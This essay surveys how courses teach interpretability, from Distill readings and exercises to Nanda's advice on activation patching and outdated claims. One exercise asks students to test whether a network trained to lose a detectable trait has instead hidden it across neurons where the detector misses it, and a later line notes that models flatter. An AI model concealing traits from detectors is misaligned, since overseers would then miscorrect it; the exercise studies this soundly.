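Courses still assign *Feature Visualization* mainly when they teach vision. Salle and Segerie built their course text, *AI Safety 101 Introduction to Vision Interpretability*, around nine papers, five of them Distill articles, including *Feature Visualization*, *Zoom In* and the article on activation atlases. Most courses now study language models, and Nanda wrote in 2022 that feature visualization does not really carry over to them. *Zoom In* is also about an image network, but its claims about features and circuits apply to any network,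 so teachers can assign it in courses on language models.

A course can also teach Distill's subjects without its articles. Erdem scheduled one lecture on understanding and visualizing convolutional networks, including pictures of neurons and adversarial examples, for November 2023 at Hacettepe University in Turkey (*Course Information*). In the opening slides of *Understanding and Visualizing Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023), Erdem credits tutorials, talks and other universities' lectures as the main sources and does not list Distill among them.

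Few of the early blog posts are still assigned. Karpathy's post on recurrent networks was an optional 40-minute reading in Ngo's introductory week in late 2022. Olah's explanation of LSTMs is not in that week's readings or on Ganguli's list. Alammar's post on the transformer remains more useful because language models still use that architecture.

Reading lists can change quickly. MAIA, a student group at MIT, runs *AI Safety Fundamentals* (2026), an eight-week summer programme with no work outside the weekly meetings. For interpretability, MAIA recommends Anthropic's 2026 article on a global workspace in language models and lists *Toy Models of Superposition*, which BlueDot had required three years earlier, as further reading.

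### Why teachers add exercises

Ngo gave participants about two hours a week for the core readings and one exercise, followed by a 90-minute discussion in groups of four to six. One exercise starts from the idea of training a network to lose an undesirable trait that researchers can detect. Participants design an experiment to find out whether the network has lost the trait or now spreads it across many neurons, where the detector misses it. Someone who has only followed the argument of *Zoom In* will find this hard, because they must decide what would count as evidence.

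Nanda argues for exercises because experiments in this field are quick. In *Concrete Steps to Get Started in Transformer Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda sees no sharp boundary between reading and research, and advises anyone who wants to engage deeply with a paper to test its basic claims on the model it studied. A student with a laptop can often repeat a paper's experiment on a small language model the same afternoon, which is rarely possible in biology.

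Activation patching is a standard technique for finding which parts of a model matter for an answer. Nanda explains it in *An Extremely Opinionated Annotated List of My Favourite Mechanistic Interpretability Papers v2* (2024) with two prompts, "Michael Jordan plays the sport of" and "Babe Ruth plays the sport of". The student runs the model on both, then reruns the second prompt with one component's activations replaced by those from the first. If the answer moves from baseball towards basketball, that component carries information about which athlete the prompt names.

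The prompts have to be nearly identical. Deleting a component might stop the model from saying "basketball" for an unrelated reason, such as losing track that the sentence is about sport. A reader can accept this quickly, but a student who first deletes components and gets a confusing result will see why it matters.

For this technique and for sparse autoencoders, Nanda sends readers to ARENA, a set of coding tutorials, before any paper, commenting "exposition + code >> papers". BlueDot lists ARENA as optional in several of its courses. ARENA's notebooks do for language models what the Lucid notebooks did for *Feature Visualization*, but they are separate from the articles, so teachers have to match notebooks to articles themselves.

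Some participants build the exercise themselves. One who took Ngo's course around October 2021 read *Feature Visualization* and considered it one of the most revealing insights about image networks in years. The participant then wrote a working version and described it in *CNN feature visualization in 50 lines of code*. Stringer (2024), in *Unravelling Superposition*, turned a BlueDot project into notebooks that teach superposition to programmers, and was runner-up for a prize for education and community building. Ngo had recommended "distilling understanding" as one of three kinds of final project, which gave participants a reason to do the work that Olah and Carter had wanted universities to reward.

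University courses go further and make research the main assignment. Bau Lab's *Week 0* has interdisciplinary teams of about three students study how language models represent concepts from outside computer science, with the aim of writing a paper fit for a major conference. Carcassi (2025), in *Mechanistic interpretability for uncovering world models*, gives students in Amsterdam one week of lectures and paper presentations before group projects begin.

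### How much to read before starting

Nanda has recommended less reading over time. *An Extremely Opinionated Annotated List of My Favourite Mechanistic Interpretability Papers* (2022) puts *Zoom In* first and the *Mathematical Framework* second, and Nanda advises working through all of *Zoom In* rather than skimming it. The 2024 list starts with the *Mathematical Framework* and openly favours recent work. In it, Nanda suggests that reading the list's summaries may be about as good as skimming the papers.

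By September 2025, Nanda was telling beginners to spend at most a month on the basics, then two to four weeks on throwaway projects of one to five days each, and then to do research in sprints of one or two weeks. Nanda thinks academics in particular make the mistake of reading for months before writing any code. He still advises beginners to read at least one paper carefully and in full, and to put little effort into most of the others.

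The reading has shrunk partly because of AI models. Nanda advises students to give a model the text of the *Mathematical Framework* and ask it to write exercises, and to ask models to criticise their own summaries of papers. Because models tend to flatter, students should pretend that someone else wrote the summary. This gives a student working alone some of the feedback that a facilitator provides. With old articles, however, a model working only from the text may repeat claims that later researchers have corrected.

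The Berkeley group follows the opposite order. Fithian expects members to finish each reading before the session, and the first four weeks are about what interpretability is for. The first reading on experiments that change a model's activations is set for 20 February, four weeks after the first meeting. A beginner who started Nanda's programme on the day of that first meeting would by then have written a small transformer and be about to start a first project.

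In April 2025 Anthropic published advice for engineers and academics who want to join its interpretability team. It advises engineers to work on the fundamentals of machine learning and get used to the uncertainty of basic science. It advises academics to learn to write clean code in a shared codebase, for instance by fixing bugs in open-source projects. This overlaps with the advice of Nanda, who also wants academics to write code and expects everyone to learn the fundamentals. Anthropic bases its advice on what a person lacks, so the right amount of reading differs from person to person.

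Much of the disagreement between Nanda and courses that teach articles in order comes from their different aims. Nanda wants to produce researchers, whereas Ngo stated that the safety curriculum did not aim to teach programming or machine learning skills. Many of its participants needed only to judge whether interpretability could make AI safer, and for them *Zoom In* followed by its critics is a sensible use of two hours. Nanda's order is more convincing for future researchers, but the evidence comes from his experience with trainees in MATS, a selective mentoring programme for AI safety research, who may do well with little reading because they already know a lot.

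### Old claims on current lists

In late 2022 Ngo recommended Karpathy's 2015 post as an introduction to recurrent networks, "one of the most widely-used neural network architectures". That was true when Karpathy wrote the post, but the same syllabus describes the transformer as the architecture behind most cutting-edge models. A beginner would have trouble reconciling the two descriptions.

In 2024, Nanda called sparse autoencoders one of the most promising tools in the field, but a year later was less enthusiastic and called the many papers making small improvements to them a fad. Students who find only the 2024 list would get an outdated picture, although Nanda warned there that best practice would probably look very different within a year or two. Nanda has also noticed that newcomers often take up topics the field has left behind, because they can't tell from the older papers that it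 has moved on.

Good reading lists flag texts that are outdated or disputed. Ngo marked the old curriculum as obsolete at the top of the page and linked to the new one. In 2022, Nanda pointed out that *Zoom In* was two and a half years old and asked readers to consider what evidence would convince them for or against its claims. Ganguli placed two critical posts directly under the *Mathematical Framework*, so students see the criticism alongside the paper. One of the posts argues that a one-layer transformer is not equivalent to a set of skip-trigrams.

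Superposition will probably need similar treatment, since Cammarata now disputes that it explains InceptionV1. In an April 2024 update, Anthropic researcher Tom Henighan accepted that the hypothesis might well be false, and compared it to caloric theory, the old belief that heat is a substance flowing between objects. Sadi Carnot used that mistaken theory to work out the cycle that still underlies the theory of heat engines. A teacher could assign *Zoom In* with Cammarata's objection and ask which of the paper's results would still hold if superposition were wrong. The hand-written curve detectors would, since they depend only on the weights between neurons, but the explanation of the car feature stored in dog detectors would not.
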